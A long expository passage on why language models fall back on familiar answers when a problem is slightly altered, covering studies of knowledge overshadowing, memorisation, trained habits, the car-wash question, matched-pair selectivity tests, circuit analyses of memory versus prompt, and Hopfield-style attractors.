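In the drawing task, GPT-4 had to write a program that drew an object upside down, along with a straight line that would normally be at the top. It put the line in the right place, which showed that it had processed the instruction, but it often left the object upright. Drawing the object in its usual orientation is reversion in the strict sense. The addition scores are less specific, because they don't distinguish answers that were ordinary base-10 sums from other mistakes.

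Added difficulty is another possible cause, as with the altered mathematics problems. Wu and colleagues concede that base 11 requires an extra digit and that sums in base 9 tend to be longer. But all four models did better in bases 8 and 16 than in 9 and 11, which are closer to 10. Programmers use bases 8 and 16, so these are more common in text, and it's hard to see another reason why adding in base 8 would be easier than in base 9. Including up to 16 worked examples in the prompt narrowed the gap between base 10 and the other bases for GPT-4 but didn't close it.

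More recent results are mixed. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) compared number puzzles in base 10 with puzzles in other bases. GPT-4o and o1-mini solved all of them, so the gap between base 10 and other bases had disappeared, at least on these simple puzzles.

It hasn't disappeared for all changed conditions. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) replaced true facts in database tables with false ones and left the questions as they were. The table below shows how many points GPT-5.4-Mini lost:

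| What the question requires | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reading a single cell | 0 |
| A longer chain of steps (level 2) | 10.13 |
| The longest chain of steps (level 3) | 18.92 |

The true and false tables require the same steps, so the number of steps alone can't explain the drop. Each extra step may give the model another chance to use a remembered fact instead of the one in the table. But the model's knowledge may also have raised its score on the true tables, where it could misread a cell and still give the right answer from memory. If so, the drop overstates how often false tables cause errors the model would not otherwise make.

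Small models still have much larger gaps. When *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) replaced a real rule with a contrary one, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for a model with 7 billion weights and from 64.2% to 36.0% for one with 3 billion. Both models had been trained with reinforcement learning, so it doesn't automatically solve the problem.

*The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested stronger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on open questions about what would follow if some fact about the world were different. These two did best of the six models but were still far from perfect. But tracing the consequences of an imaginary change is difficult in itself, so these scores are weaker evidence about whether models fall back on familiar answers than a comparison with matched, unchanged questions would be.

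### When one part of the prompt suppresses another

A near variant usually contains many words that point to the familiar problem and only a few that point away from it. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term *knowledge overshadowing* for cases in which a model responds to one condition in a prompt and neglects another. In one example, a model asked to name a famous singer in North Korea answered Kim Jong Un, because "North Korea" overshadowed "singer".

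The group then looked for a mathematical law. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, trained models from scratch on artificial text, so that they knew exactly how often everything occurred. The text contained pairs of statement types that shared most of their tokens but had a different distinguishing part and a different answer. The researchers varied three quantities:

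- **P**, the relative popularity, is the number of examples of the common type divided by the number of the rare type.
- **L**, the relative length, is the length of the shared and distinguishing parts together, divided by the length of the distinguishing part.
- **S** is the size of the model, measured by its number of weights.

They measured the result with a ratio, R. The numerator is the rate at which the model gives the common answer to a rare prompt, and the denominator is the rate at which it gives that answer to a common prompt, where it is correct. An R of 0 means the model never confuses the two prompts, and an R of 1 means it completely ignores the part that distinguishes them. Since the numerator counts only the common answer, it is very close to a count of reversions.

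When the researchers varied one quantity at a time, R rose along a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

R(P) = α log(P / P₀), R(L) = β log(L / L₀), R(S) = γ log(S / S₀).

Here α, β and γ are fitted constants that set the slope of each line, and P₀, L₀ and S₀ are the values at which R would be zero. Each tenfold increase therefore adds the same amount to R. If R were 0.2 at a popularity ratio of 10 and 0.4 at a ratio of 100, the law would predict 0.6 at 1,000. At a ratio of a million it would predict 1.2, but R can't exceed 1, so the line must flatten somewhere. The experiments covered ratios only up to 100. A famous riddle may well be thousands of times as common as its variant, so the law can't safely predict how often a model will revert to the familiar answer at such ratios.

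Within the range they tested, the researchers used the law to predict how existing models of up to 13 billion weights would behave after further training on invented facts in ordinary language. The predictions differed from the true rate, R, by an average of 8.0% of its value. If a model's true R was 0.50, a typical prediction would be 0.46 or 0.54.

The length variable is the most relevant to near variants. If an altered riddle differs from the original by two tokens, L is 30 when the riddle has 60 tokens and 5 when it has ten. The law predicts more reversion for the longer riddle. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in which a cat in a sealed box has a 50% chance of being alive. When they asked in one short sentence about a dead cat placed in the box, GPT-4o correctly answered 0%. When they listed the contents of the box at greater length, it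 answered 50%. But the longer prompt also mentioned radioactive material, which made it more similar to the famous version. This familiarity, rather than the length, could have caused the error, and one response to each prompt isn't enough to tell which did.

The finding about size is surprising, since larger models usually do better. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that models in four families recall facts more reliably as the models get larger and the topics more common. That is a different measure, since a larger model may recall a rare fact better when nothing competes with it, and still confuse it more often with a common fact worded almost the same way. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) also describes larger models as more prone to overshadowing, though it treats popularity as the main cause. However, the artificial text in the original experiments consisted of randomly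 chosen tokens, so larger models couldn't use their better understanding of language, and the finding may not apply to real riddles.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to remove the effect of the prior while the model was writing. They hid the neglected word and recorded which answers the model then considered probable. If X is the full prompt, X′ the prompt with the word hidden and y a possible next token, the corrected score is

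log p(y | X) − log p(y | X′).

By Bayes' rule, the prior cancels out, so this difference depends only on how well the hidden word fits the answer. In the "owl" example, only the 950-to-1 evidence for "owl" would remain. Without a restriction, the method could select absurd words that happen to fit, so it mostly chooses among tokens with at least 1% of the top candidate's probability.

In one of their tests, the model has to end a well-known proverb with an unusual word. Subtracting an estimate of the prior raised the accuracy of a small Llama 2 model from 28.8% to 41.9%. This supports the probability account, since the correction wouldn't help if the prior played no part. But the model still failed on most of the proverbs, so either the estimate was poor or something else was also wrong.

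### Memorising and learning to reason at the same time

Wu and colleagues reject the common view that evidence of reciting is evidence against reasoning, and vice versa, even though their paper's title presents the two as alternatives. The models that did best under the usual conditions generally also did best under the changed ones, so some of their ability carried over.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, because they controlled what the models memorised. They used puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. In one, Oliver says something like "I am a knight and Jacob is a knave", and the solver has to work out what each of them is. A program can generate any number of these puzzles. It can also make a near variant of every training puzzle by changing one statement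 so that the solution changes, then computing the new solution.

Their memorisation score combines accuracy with consistency:

memorisation score = accuracy × (1 − consistency ratio),

where the consistency ratio is the share of correctly solved puzzles that the model also solves after a small change. If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles but only 36 of those 90 in their altered form, the consistency ratio is 0.4 and the score is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. In other words, it solved 54 of the 100 puzzles only in their original form.

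A high score doesn't prove memorisation. With two islanders there are four possible answers, so a model that guesses at random would solve a quarter of the original puzzles and fail three quarters of those after the change. It would score 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19, without having memorised anything. The score also counts every wrong answer to a variant, not only those that repeat the original's solution, so it doesn't measure how often the model reverts to that solution.

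Without any special training, GPT-4o solved 68% of the puzzles with two islanders but only 11% of those with eight. Xie and colleagues then trained GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B further, mostly on sets of 1,000 puzzles. The models reached nearly 100% on the easier training puzzles but struggled with slightly altered versions, which gave them high memorisation scores. They also got better at puzzles they had never seen, and their accuracy on these kept rising as they memorised more of the training set.

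This happened even when the training examples contained only questions and answers, with no reasoning steps. The improvement also carried over to puzzles with a different number of islanders, which memorizing the answers can't explain. Results were similar for a second family of logic puzzles.

The study shows that a high memorisation score is no evidence that a model lacks a general method. A model that gives the familiar answer to a slightly changed problem may still have learned a procedure that would solve it. The study doesn't show that memorising helps a model to reason, since longer training could produce both memorisation and reasoning.

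### Habits from later training

After training a model on web text, developers use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers to sample requests. This stage uses the same penalty, so whatever is common in those answers also becomes more probable. If most of them present advice as a bulleted list, the model will tend to write bulleted lists. McCoy and colleagues left this stage out of their analysis.

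This training also has the opposite effect, because it teaches models to follow instructions at all. In one comparison in *The Table Says Otherwise*, it raised accuracy on the unaltered tables from 5.14% to 68.22%.

In September 2025, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse IFEval*, tested whether models can set aside the habits from this stage when a user asks them to. The researchers, from ByteDance and several Chinese universities, looked for patterns in common fine-tuning data and wrote instructions that go against them. The test has 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, in eight categories. The table shows English scores for two OpenAI models and for two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, one of which writes out its reasoning before it answers:

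| Kind of instruction | o3 | GPT-5 | Qwen3, reasoning | Qwen3, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that a question is flawed | 56.7 | 60.0 | 5.9 | 34.8 |
| Make deliberate writing errors | 88.4 | 83.7 | 56.6 | 35.7 |
| Write code without comments | 82.9 | 83.7 | 79.7 | 85.4 |
| Avoid the usual formatting | 68.4 | 72.7 | 57.9 | 21.7 |
| Answer some questions wrongly on purpose | 78.9 | 75.3 | 58.4 | 21.9 |
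| "Instructional induction" | 70.6 | 64.9 | 40.3 | 46.8 |
| Follow an instruction that changes partway | 84.6 | 78.4 | 64.8 | 59.3 |
| Answer from a premise that contradicts the facts | 82.1 | 76.5 | 68.5 | 51.9 |
| Overall | 75.7 | 73.7 | 54.2 | 40.3 |

o3 had the highest overall score of the 22 models in English. The lowest was 30.4, for a smaller Qwen3 model without reasoning.

Flawed questions were the hardest category. In one example, two workshops assemble 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the question is how many they assemble in 20 days. The correct total is 1,520, but the options are 1,516, 1,517, 1,518 and 1,519. The model should point out that none of the options is right, but if it treats this as an ordinary multiple-choice question, it will pick one anyway.

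The overall scores support the researchers' conclusion that reasoning helps models overcome their trained habits, but the scores on flawed questions don't. On those questions, the reasoning version of Qwen3 235B scored 5.9, while the other version scored 34.8. The smaller Qwen3 30B shows the same pattern, with 11.1 against 27.0, and so do both models in Chinese. Reasoning may make a model search harder for an answer among the options, though the researchers didn't examine this.

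*Inverse IFEval* attributes the failures to supervised fine-tuning, but it doesn't compare the models with versions that skipped this stage. Some of the habits could come from earlier training, since exam questions on the web also nearly always have a correct option. Some tasks may also be difficult for a different reason. One task is to write three sentences with one typing error in the first, two in the second and three in the third, which requires careful counting as well as bad spelling. Asking instead for one, two and three adjectives would show how much of the failure comes from the counting.

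The researchers compared the results with scores on IFEval, an older test of ordinary instructions. Qwen3 235B without reasoning ranked fifth on IFEval but fifteenth on the new test, so a general inability to follow instructions is unlikely to be the only reason for its low score.

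## How a stored answer and the prompt compete for the output

Researchers have used a question that spread on social media in February 2026 to measure separately how much the usual answer and the details of the prompt influence the output. Someone wants to wash their car and asks, "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four chatbots in the original post recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

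This is a near variant of ordinary questions about short trips, such as going out for coffee, where walking is the sensible answer. Unlike the surgeon riddle, it has no single famous original, so "walk" is the canonical solution to a whole type of question. The reader also has to infer the condition that decides the answer, which is that the car must be at the car wash. The car's current location isn't given either, but driving it there is possible only if it is somewhere else.

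Felix Wunderlich of Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one service, tested the question in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. On a single try, 11 of the 53 models chose driving. Only five did so in all ten repeated runs, and 33 never did. Of 10,000 people who had to pick one of the two answers, 71.5% chose driving, so a fair number of people also get it wrong when they answer quickly.

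Each model also had to give a reason, and some reasons make the scores look less reliable. Perplexity's Sonar chose driving on the single try because walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. In the ten later runs, it gave the same reason but chose walking every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, but still chose walking.

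### Varying the distance

To find out how much the distance and the errand each contribute, Li and colleagues used seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Such models show the exact probability of every possible next word. The researchers added "Final:" after each question and compared the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" as the next word. Their score is the *log-odds* of walking against driving:

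s = log p(walk) − log p(drive).

A score of 0 means the two words are equally probable. With natural logarithms, a score of 2.3 means "walk" is ten times as probable as "drive", and a score of −2.3 means the reverse. With the car wash 100 metres away, six of the seven models gave "walk" a higher probability than "drive" in all six wordings of the question. Their average scores ranged from 2.2 (odds of about 9 to 1) to 13.8 (about a million to 1).

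The researchers then changed the distance in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. As a control, they did the same with questions about going to a coffee shop, where the distance is the only consideration. If the need to bring the car decided the answer, the car-wash score would stay below zero at every distance and hardly change. Instead, it fell gradually as the distance grew, much as the coffee-shop score did. The correlation between the two curves was between 0.80 and 0.97. The main difference was that the car-wash curve was lower:

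| Model | Coffee shop, score at 10 m | Car wash, score at 10 m | Average difference, all distances | Coffee shop, first "drive" | Car wash, first "drive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.7 | 12.8 | −10.1 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.8 | 5.0 | −4.9 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.8 | 11.8 | −7.1 | 3 km | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.4 | 4.9 | −2.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 6.1 | 2.4 | −2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
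| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.6 | 2.7 | −2.0 | never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 500 m | 10 m |

At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B has a coffee-shop score of 8.4, which means that "walk" is about 4,400 times as probable as "drive". Its car-wash score is 4.9, which means that "walk" is about 130 times as probable. Changing the errand to the car wash cuts the odds of "walk" by a factor of 33, but they were so high that "walk" is still far more probable. The preference for walking weakens with distance, and at 2 kilometres "drive" finally becomes the more probable answer for the car wash.

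GPT-OSS-120B gets the question right, although the errand lowers its score slightly less than Qwen3-32B's, by 3.0 compared with 3.5 at 10 metres. It favours driving because it barely favoured walking even for coffee 10 metres away.

Li and colleagues conclude that the hidden condition shifts the decision by a roughly constant amount but doesn't determine it. This fits the account based on Bayes' rule, since adding a constant to the log-odds multiplies the odds by a constant.

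The shift is less constant than this summary suggests. For Qwen3-8B, the two scores differ by 8.8 at 10 metres but by only 4.9 on average. The high correlations don't show that the shift is constant, because any two curves that fall steadily with distance will be correlated. A sloping curve also doesn't prove that a model has overlooked the need to bring the car, since someone who knows the car has to be there would be even surer about driving if the car wash were 50 kilometres away. The better evidence is that six models switch from "drive" to "walk" as the car wash gets closer, which no one who understood the errand would do.

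The scores also measure a model's immediate answer, without any reasoning, and may not match the advice it would normally give. By this measure, GPT-OSS-20B favours walking to a coffee shop 100 kilometres away. GPT-OSS-120B is the only model that does well on these scores, but it chose driving in only one of ten runs of Wunderlich's test, which required a reason.

The curves had similar shapes when the errand was to fill the tank at a petrol station or to replace a flat tyre at a tyre shop. The answer key for the tyre shop is doubtful, though, because the correct answer is to drive there, and the researchers' own list of hidden conditions includes driving on a flat tyre as an example of a plan that fails.

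In other cases the condition prevailed. Li and colleagues asked six of the models about a cheaper shop that doesn't offer the needed service, and five chose correctly at every price difference. When asked about taking a heavy purchase home, four of the six chose correctly at every distance. The curves with and without the condition were again correlated, but the condition shifted them by more than the model's preference for the tempting option.

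### Right for the wrong reason

A model that recommends driving to the car wash may have considered that the car needs to be there, or it may recommend driving whenever the choice is between walking and driving. Telling these apart requires a matched question where the car isn't needed, such as whether to walk or drive to the same car wash to buy a gift card.

Li and colleagues wrote two sets of such questions. One, the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), has 500 prompts, most of which combine a tempting cue with an unstated condition. They tested 14 models on it. Average accuracy was 84.2% on the 142 basic questions in which the condition applied, but only 61.5% when some object had to be at the destination, as with the car wash. Stronger cues also lowered accuracy. In 19 scenarios that came in three versions, accuracy was 84.3% with a weak cue, such as a distance of two miles, and 70.0%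 with a strong one, such as 50 metres.

HOB also contains versions without the condition, but their length differs from that of the originals by about ten words on average, so other changes in the text could affect the answer. The second set, CORE-100, fixes this with 100 matched pairs that differ by only a few words. In one pair, the only change is that a couch becomes a lamp, which is light enough to carry. The researchers kept a pair only if at least four of five human raters agreed on the best action in each version and the preferred action changed between the two. Ten models chose between two labelled options, seven times for each version.

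The result is the model's *selectivity*:

S = pA − pR.

Here pA is how often the model chooses the action that the condition requires when the condition applies, and pR is how often it chooses the same action after the condition has been removed. A model that always recommends driving has pA = 1 and pR = 1. It would get full marks on a test made up only of questions like the car wash one, but its selectivity is 0. A model that always adjusts correctly has a selectivity of 1. The table shows the results, with selectivity calculated from unrounded figures:

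| Model | pA (condition applies) | pR (condition removed) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| *Human raters* | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 |
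| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |

All ten models applied a condition that was absent more often than they missed one that was present. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a condition, so it would rank first on a test without matched pairs. With matched pairs it ranks fourth, because in 19 of the 100 pairs it usually chose the more demanding action in both versions.

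DeepSeek V4 Pro is the only model that scored above the human reference of 0.867, but the margin is much smaller than the uncertainty in its score, which could plausibly be anywhere from 0.82 to 0.92. The reference also favors people, because the researchers selected the pairs on which those same raters agreed, and this rule meant the raters' selectivity couldn't have fallen below 0.6. Another group of people would probably score somewhat lower.

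Choosing the more demanding action when it isn't needed is the opposite error from reverting to the habit of walking short distances. Models may have learned to be cautious, or to expect a catch in questions like this, but the study doesn't investigate the cause. Selectivity counts the two errors equally, even though driving 50 metres to buy a gift card is only wasteful, while walking to the car wash to get the car washed defeats the purpose.

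Reversion proper was most common in the 16 pairs that resemble the car wash question. The average pA was 0.73 for these pairs and 0.92 to 1.00 for other kinds of condition. GPT-5.4 chose the right action in 47% of its answers and Llama 4 Scout in 28%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro always did. The car wash question had been public for months when the researchers tested these models in July 2026, so some models may have learned from discussions of it.

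Li and colleagues tested whether models could use the condition when they didn't have to infer it, by adding a clause that stated it, for example that the couch is far too heavy to carry. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy rose from 80% to 97% and GPT-OSS-120B's from 87% to 98%. An irrelevant clause of similar length, about the colour of the couch's cover, had almost no effect, and general instructions to think first rarely raised selectivity. Much of these two models' difficulty was therefore in inferring the unstated condition. That difficulty can't explain failures on the surgeon riddle, because the riddle states the deciding fact.

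Graders can make the same mistake as the models. GPT-5.4 graded a sample of the answers after being told which hidden condition each pair tested. For versions without the condition, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. It made no errors when it saw only the question, the correct answer and the response.

### Requests that always contain a trap

The results of a July 2026 study seem much worse. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *salience bias* for the tendency to work with conspicuous details, especially numbers, and overlook an unstated requirement. Its test, SaliTrap, has 1,145 requests with an impossible premise, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Each request also contains about six numbers on average, which can lead the model to calculate something. To pass, a model has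 to point out the problem and not produce a plan.

Claude Opus 4.7 did best, avoiding the trap in 54.8% of cases, followed by GPT-5.5 with 45.5%. Eight of the twelve models avoided it in less than 30%. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most selective model on CORE-100, came tenth with 14.4%. GPT-5.4 came fourth with 41.2%, but it was second to last on CORE-100.

The rankings probably differ partly because the test formats differ. CORE-100 offers the right action as one of two options, while SaliTrap requires the model to object to the user's plan without being asked. Recognizing the right action and raising an unprompted objection may be largely separate abilities. SaliTrap also contains no matched requests with a workable plan, so a model that objected to everything would get full marks.

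The low scores also reflect how the researchers chose the requests. They tried candidates on a pool of four strong models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, rewrote those that a model answered correctly, and kept requests that caused failures. Even the two best scores therefore come from requests chosen partly because models like these failed them. Wu and colleagues say that the test is meant to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how common they are in everyday use.

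They also argue that the models have the relevant knowledge but fail to apply it. In about 13% of replies from the two Claude models and 44% of those from GLM-5.1, the model recognised the problem early and then produced the plan anyway. The researchers took such cases from four models and asked again, either revealing the trap or asking about the fact without the surrounding story. More than 90% of the new replies were correct.

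A model may recognise a problem and still not act on it, as the cousin riddle suggested. But the follow-up covered only cases in which the model had shown that it knew the fact. For most models, the more common failure was never mentioning the problem, and the follow-up didn't test whether they knew the fact in those cases.

### Memory and prompt inside the network

Experiments on questions and answers can show that a familiar answer and the prompt both influence the output, but not where in the network this happens. To find out where, researchers examine parts of the network directly.

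A language model keeps a long list of numbers for each token in the text and updates it layer by layer. In each layer, *attention heads* bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and *feed-forward layers* process each token's list separately. Both add their outputs to the list. Researchers have traced much of the models' factual knowledge to the feed-forward layers. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a score, called a *logit*, for each possible next word.

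The difference between two words' logits equals their log-odds, which Li and colleagues plotted against distance. Because the model adds its parts' outputs together, researchers can estimate how much each part shifts this difference toward one word or the other.

The roles of the two kinds of parts overlap somewhat. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes an attention head in GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, that can turn a country's name into the name of its capital. The head is active mainly on prompts about countries and inactive in other tasks.

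In an early study of this competition, *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) also used capitals. They told models that "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital of Poland. A model could answer Warsaw, which it had learned in training, or London, which was in the prompt. They paired each of 248 countries and territories with the capitals of all the others, which gave almost 63,000 prompts. Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, gave the capital it had learned in 43% of cases and the one from the prompt in 26%.

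The more often a country occurred in Pythia's training text, the more often the model gave the remembered capital. That text is public, so the researchers could count the occurrences, which makes this direct evidence that frequency in training strengthens the stored answer. Larger Pythia models also relied more on memory.

The researchers then looked for attention heads that favoured one answer and changed the strength of their output. When they multiplied the output of one "memory head", which favoured the remembered answer, by −0.7, the model gave the prompt's answer in 86.2% of cases and the remembered one in only 4%. Changing a single head can therefore determine the outcome. But this result overstates the head's normal contribution, because a negative multiplier reverses the head's effect instead of switching it off. Strengthening the head raised remembered answers only from 43% to 50%.

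The head promotes geographical words in general. When Yu and colleagues applied the same change to a broader collection of facts, such as which company developed a product, the model gave both the stored answer and the prompt's answer less often, and other answers more often. So the head controls the recall of capitals but is not a general switch between memory and prompt.

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used that broader collection from the start. A typical prompt begins with "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google", and the model must then complete "iPhone was developed by". The smallest GPT-2 gave the false answer from the prompt in 96% of cases. The much larger Pythia-6.9B did so less often and gave the true answer in about 30% of cases.

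In GPT-2, several attention heads in the later layers copied "Google" from the prompt. Two other heads favoured "Apple", mainly by lowering the score of "Google"; they hardly raised the score of "Apple". When the researchers made these two heads respond five times as strongly to the word "Google" in the prompt, the share of true answers rose from 4% to 50%. A similar change to three heads in Pythia also raised it to 50%. By this account, the model can give the remembered answer because it suppresses the one in the prompt, even if the memory itself gets no stronger.

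### What later studies changed

Two studies from 2025 repeated these experiments with similar results, but showed that the results support a narrower conclusion. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether the heads recognise false statements. They replaced the false statement in each prompt with the true one, so that the model only had to repeat it. If the heads suppressed only false statements, strengthening the heads should not have reduced accuracy. But making them ten times as strong reduced the accuracy of both GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B to below 70%. The heads apparently suppress copying whether or not the copied word is true.

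The correct answer was also part of the subject in 62% of GPT-2's prompts, as in product names that begin with the company's name. With the heads strengthened, GPT-2 gave the true answer in 71% of these cases but in only 23% of the others. Much of what had looked like recall was therefore probably copying from elsewhere in the prompt. Pythia depended less on such hints, but for prompts without them the change raised its share of true answers only from about 30% to 40%.

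*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur et al., 2025) turned the unfinished sentence into a question. The prompt stated that Google developed the iPhone, then asked which company developed it. The share of GPT-2's answers that were true rose from about 5% to 50%, with no change to the network. The two figures come from somewhat different sets of prompts, but the gap is large. The original prompts repeated a sentence word for word, which encourages copying, so they exaggerated the prompt's influence.

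The same researchers applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model. They found only one head that strongly favoured the false answer, and the heads that favoured the true one contributed little individually. Turning off the head that favoured the false answer, or strengthening two of those that favoured the true one, raised the share of true answers from 15% to at most 22%. Dotsinski and colleagues leave open two possible explanations, that larger models spread this work over more heads and that the method is poor at finding the relevant parts in them.

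### From single facts to whole solutions

The main result of these studies is that remembered answers and the prompt contribute through different parts of the network, and that changing one part can change which answer the model gives. Competition is therefore more than a metaphor, at least in small models. Because the final score is a sum of many contributions, a hidden condition could shift a decision without settling it. This is only a possible explanation, since the output of one part depends on what earlier parts have added.

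For the capital and iPhone prompts, the model only has to copy "London" or "Google" from the text. In near variants such as altered logic puzzles or programming tasks, the solution usually isn't in the prompt, so the model has to work it out. The stored answer then competes with the result of a calculation, and heads that promote or suppress copying may matter little. The altered surgeon riddle is closer to the experiments because the word "father" is in the prompt, but the model still has to recognise it as the answer.

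In the experiments, the competition between the stored answer and the prompt ends after a word or two, but in a program it can recur at every token. If a model begins with the usual first lines of a well-known program, those lines make the usual next lines more probable. A small initial advantage for the stored solution could grow in this way, though none of these studies examined answers that long.

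The networks also differ greatly from current chatbots. The largest has 8 billion weights, and none had been trained to follow instructions. The behavioural tests cover strong recent models but not their internal workings. Li and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by tracing how a network processes matched pairs such as those in CORE-100. The two versions in each pair differ by only a few words, so researchers could copy internal values from the network's run on one version into its run on the other and see which values change the answer.

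## Whether stored solutions act as attractors

The circuit experiments on small networks treat the output as a sum in which a remembered answer can outweigh the prompt. The attractor account makes the stronger claim that a model reading a slightly altered problem moves step by step into the state it would have reached from the original, so the effect of the alteration disappears along the way. The mathematical definition of "attractor" suggests testing this by disturbing the system and seeing whether it returns to the same state.

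### Fixed points, attractors and basins

A *dynamical system* consists of a state and a rule that turns each state into the next. *Meta-Learning Deep Energy-Based Memory Models* (2019) writes the rule as

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = f(x⁽ᵏ⁾),

where x is the state and k counts the steps. A *fixed point* is a state that the rule leaves unchanged.

Suppose the state is a single number and the rule is to average it with 6. Starting from 10, the system goes to 8, 7, 6.5 and ever closer to 6. Since 6 stays where it is and nearby numbers approach it, 6 is an *attractor*. Its *basin* is the set of starting points that lead to it, which here is every number. If the rule is instead "double the number and subtract 6", 6 is still a fixed point, but nearby numbers move away from it (7 goes to 8, 10 and 14), so it is no longer an attractor.

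A system that starts exactly at 6 behaves the same way under both rules, and the difference appears only if it starts slightly to one side. Similarly, a model's perfect recital of a famous riddle shows that the model has stored the riddle, but not that the riddle is an attractor.

Real computations stop after a limited number of steps and may never reach an exact fixed point. *Equilibrium Reasoners* (2026) therefore also counts a stable region, or a small set of recurring states, as an attractor. Under this looser definition, nearby states must still move toward the attractor.

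### A memory with five units

The standard example of a memory that works this way is the Hopfield network, which the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982. Each of its units has the value +1 or −1. To store a pattern ξ, the network gives each pair of units i and j the weight

wᵢⱼ = ξᵢ ξⱼ,

which is +1 if the two units have the same value in the pattern and −1 if they differ. To update a unit, the network multiplies the value of every other unit by the weight that connects the two, and adds up the results. The unit becomes +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative, and keeps its value if the sum is zero. Units update one at a time.

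The *energy* of a state s measures how badly it fits the weights:

E = −Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ,

where the sum includes each pair of units once. The table shows what happens in a network of five units after someone flips the second one:

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored pattern | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −10 |
| Unit 2 flipped | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −2 |
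| After unit 2 updates | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −10 |

In the stored pattern, all ten pairs fit their weights, so the energy is −10. If unit 2 flips, its four pairs no longer fit, and the energy rises to 4 − 6 = −2. The weights between unit 2 and units 1, 3, 4 and 5 are −1, −1, −1 and +1, and those units have the values +1, +1, +1 and −1. Multiplying each weight by its unit's value and adding the results gives −1 − 1 − 1 − 1 = −4, so unit 2 returns to −1. The other units keep their values even if they update first.

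An update never raises the energy. In *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, Pham (2026) explains that this guarantees that such a network settles at a fixed point. The five-unit network also recovers from two flips. After three flips, the state is closer to the pattern's mirror image (−1, +1, −1, −1, +1), which has the same energy, and the network settles there instead. Networks that store many patterns can also settle in *spurious states*, some of which mix parts of several memories.

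### What the analogy claims

In the analogy, the stored pattern is a famous problem together with its solution, and the flipped unit is the user's change. The model restores the original, just as the network restores unit 2. This is useful in a memory because it can repair a damaged input, but the update rule cannot distinguish damage from a deliberate change.

One important weakness of the comparison is that a language model keeps the prompt and can use it again for every new token. A Hopfield network overwrites its input, so once it has settled, it has no record that unit 2 was ever different.

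The change also often has a visible effect even when the model gives the familiar answer. In the car wash experiments, the errand made "walk" much less probable, but usually still more probable than "drive". In the puzzle about the condemned man, models repeated the altered detail about the lions but still chose them. In both cases, the model seems to have processed the change but given more weight to the familiar answer.

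That doesn't rule out a return at some other stage of the process, and researchers disagree about which stage matters.

### Layers, tokens and turns as time

An attractor exists only relative to a rule that the system applies over and over. Studies of language models have used four kinds of step:

| What counts as time | The state | One step | Same rule at every step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | the numbers a model keeps for a token | one layer | no, each layer has its own weights |
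| Generated tokens | the text so far | write one more token | yes, but the text keeps growing |
| Repeated turns | the conversation so far | write one more message | yes, if the set-up stays the same |
| Revisions, in text-diffusion models | a whole passage | revise all its tokens | nearly, but the assumed amount of noise falls |

*The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* (2026) points out that a language model has no loop while it computes a single token, because information passes once through a fixed stack of layers. Writing an answer token by token does form a loop. The paper uses "attractor" only for a state that researchers have shown a system converges toward, and it accepts that a layered network can have such states.

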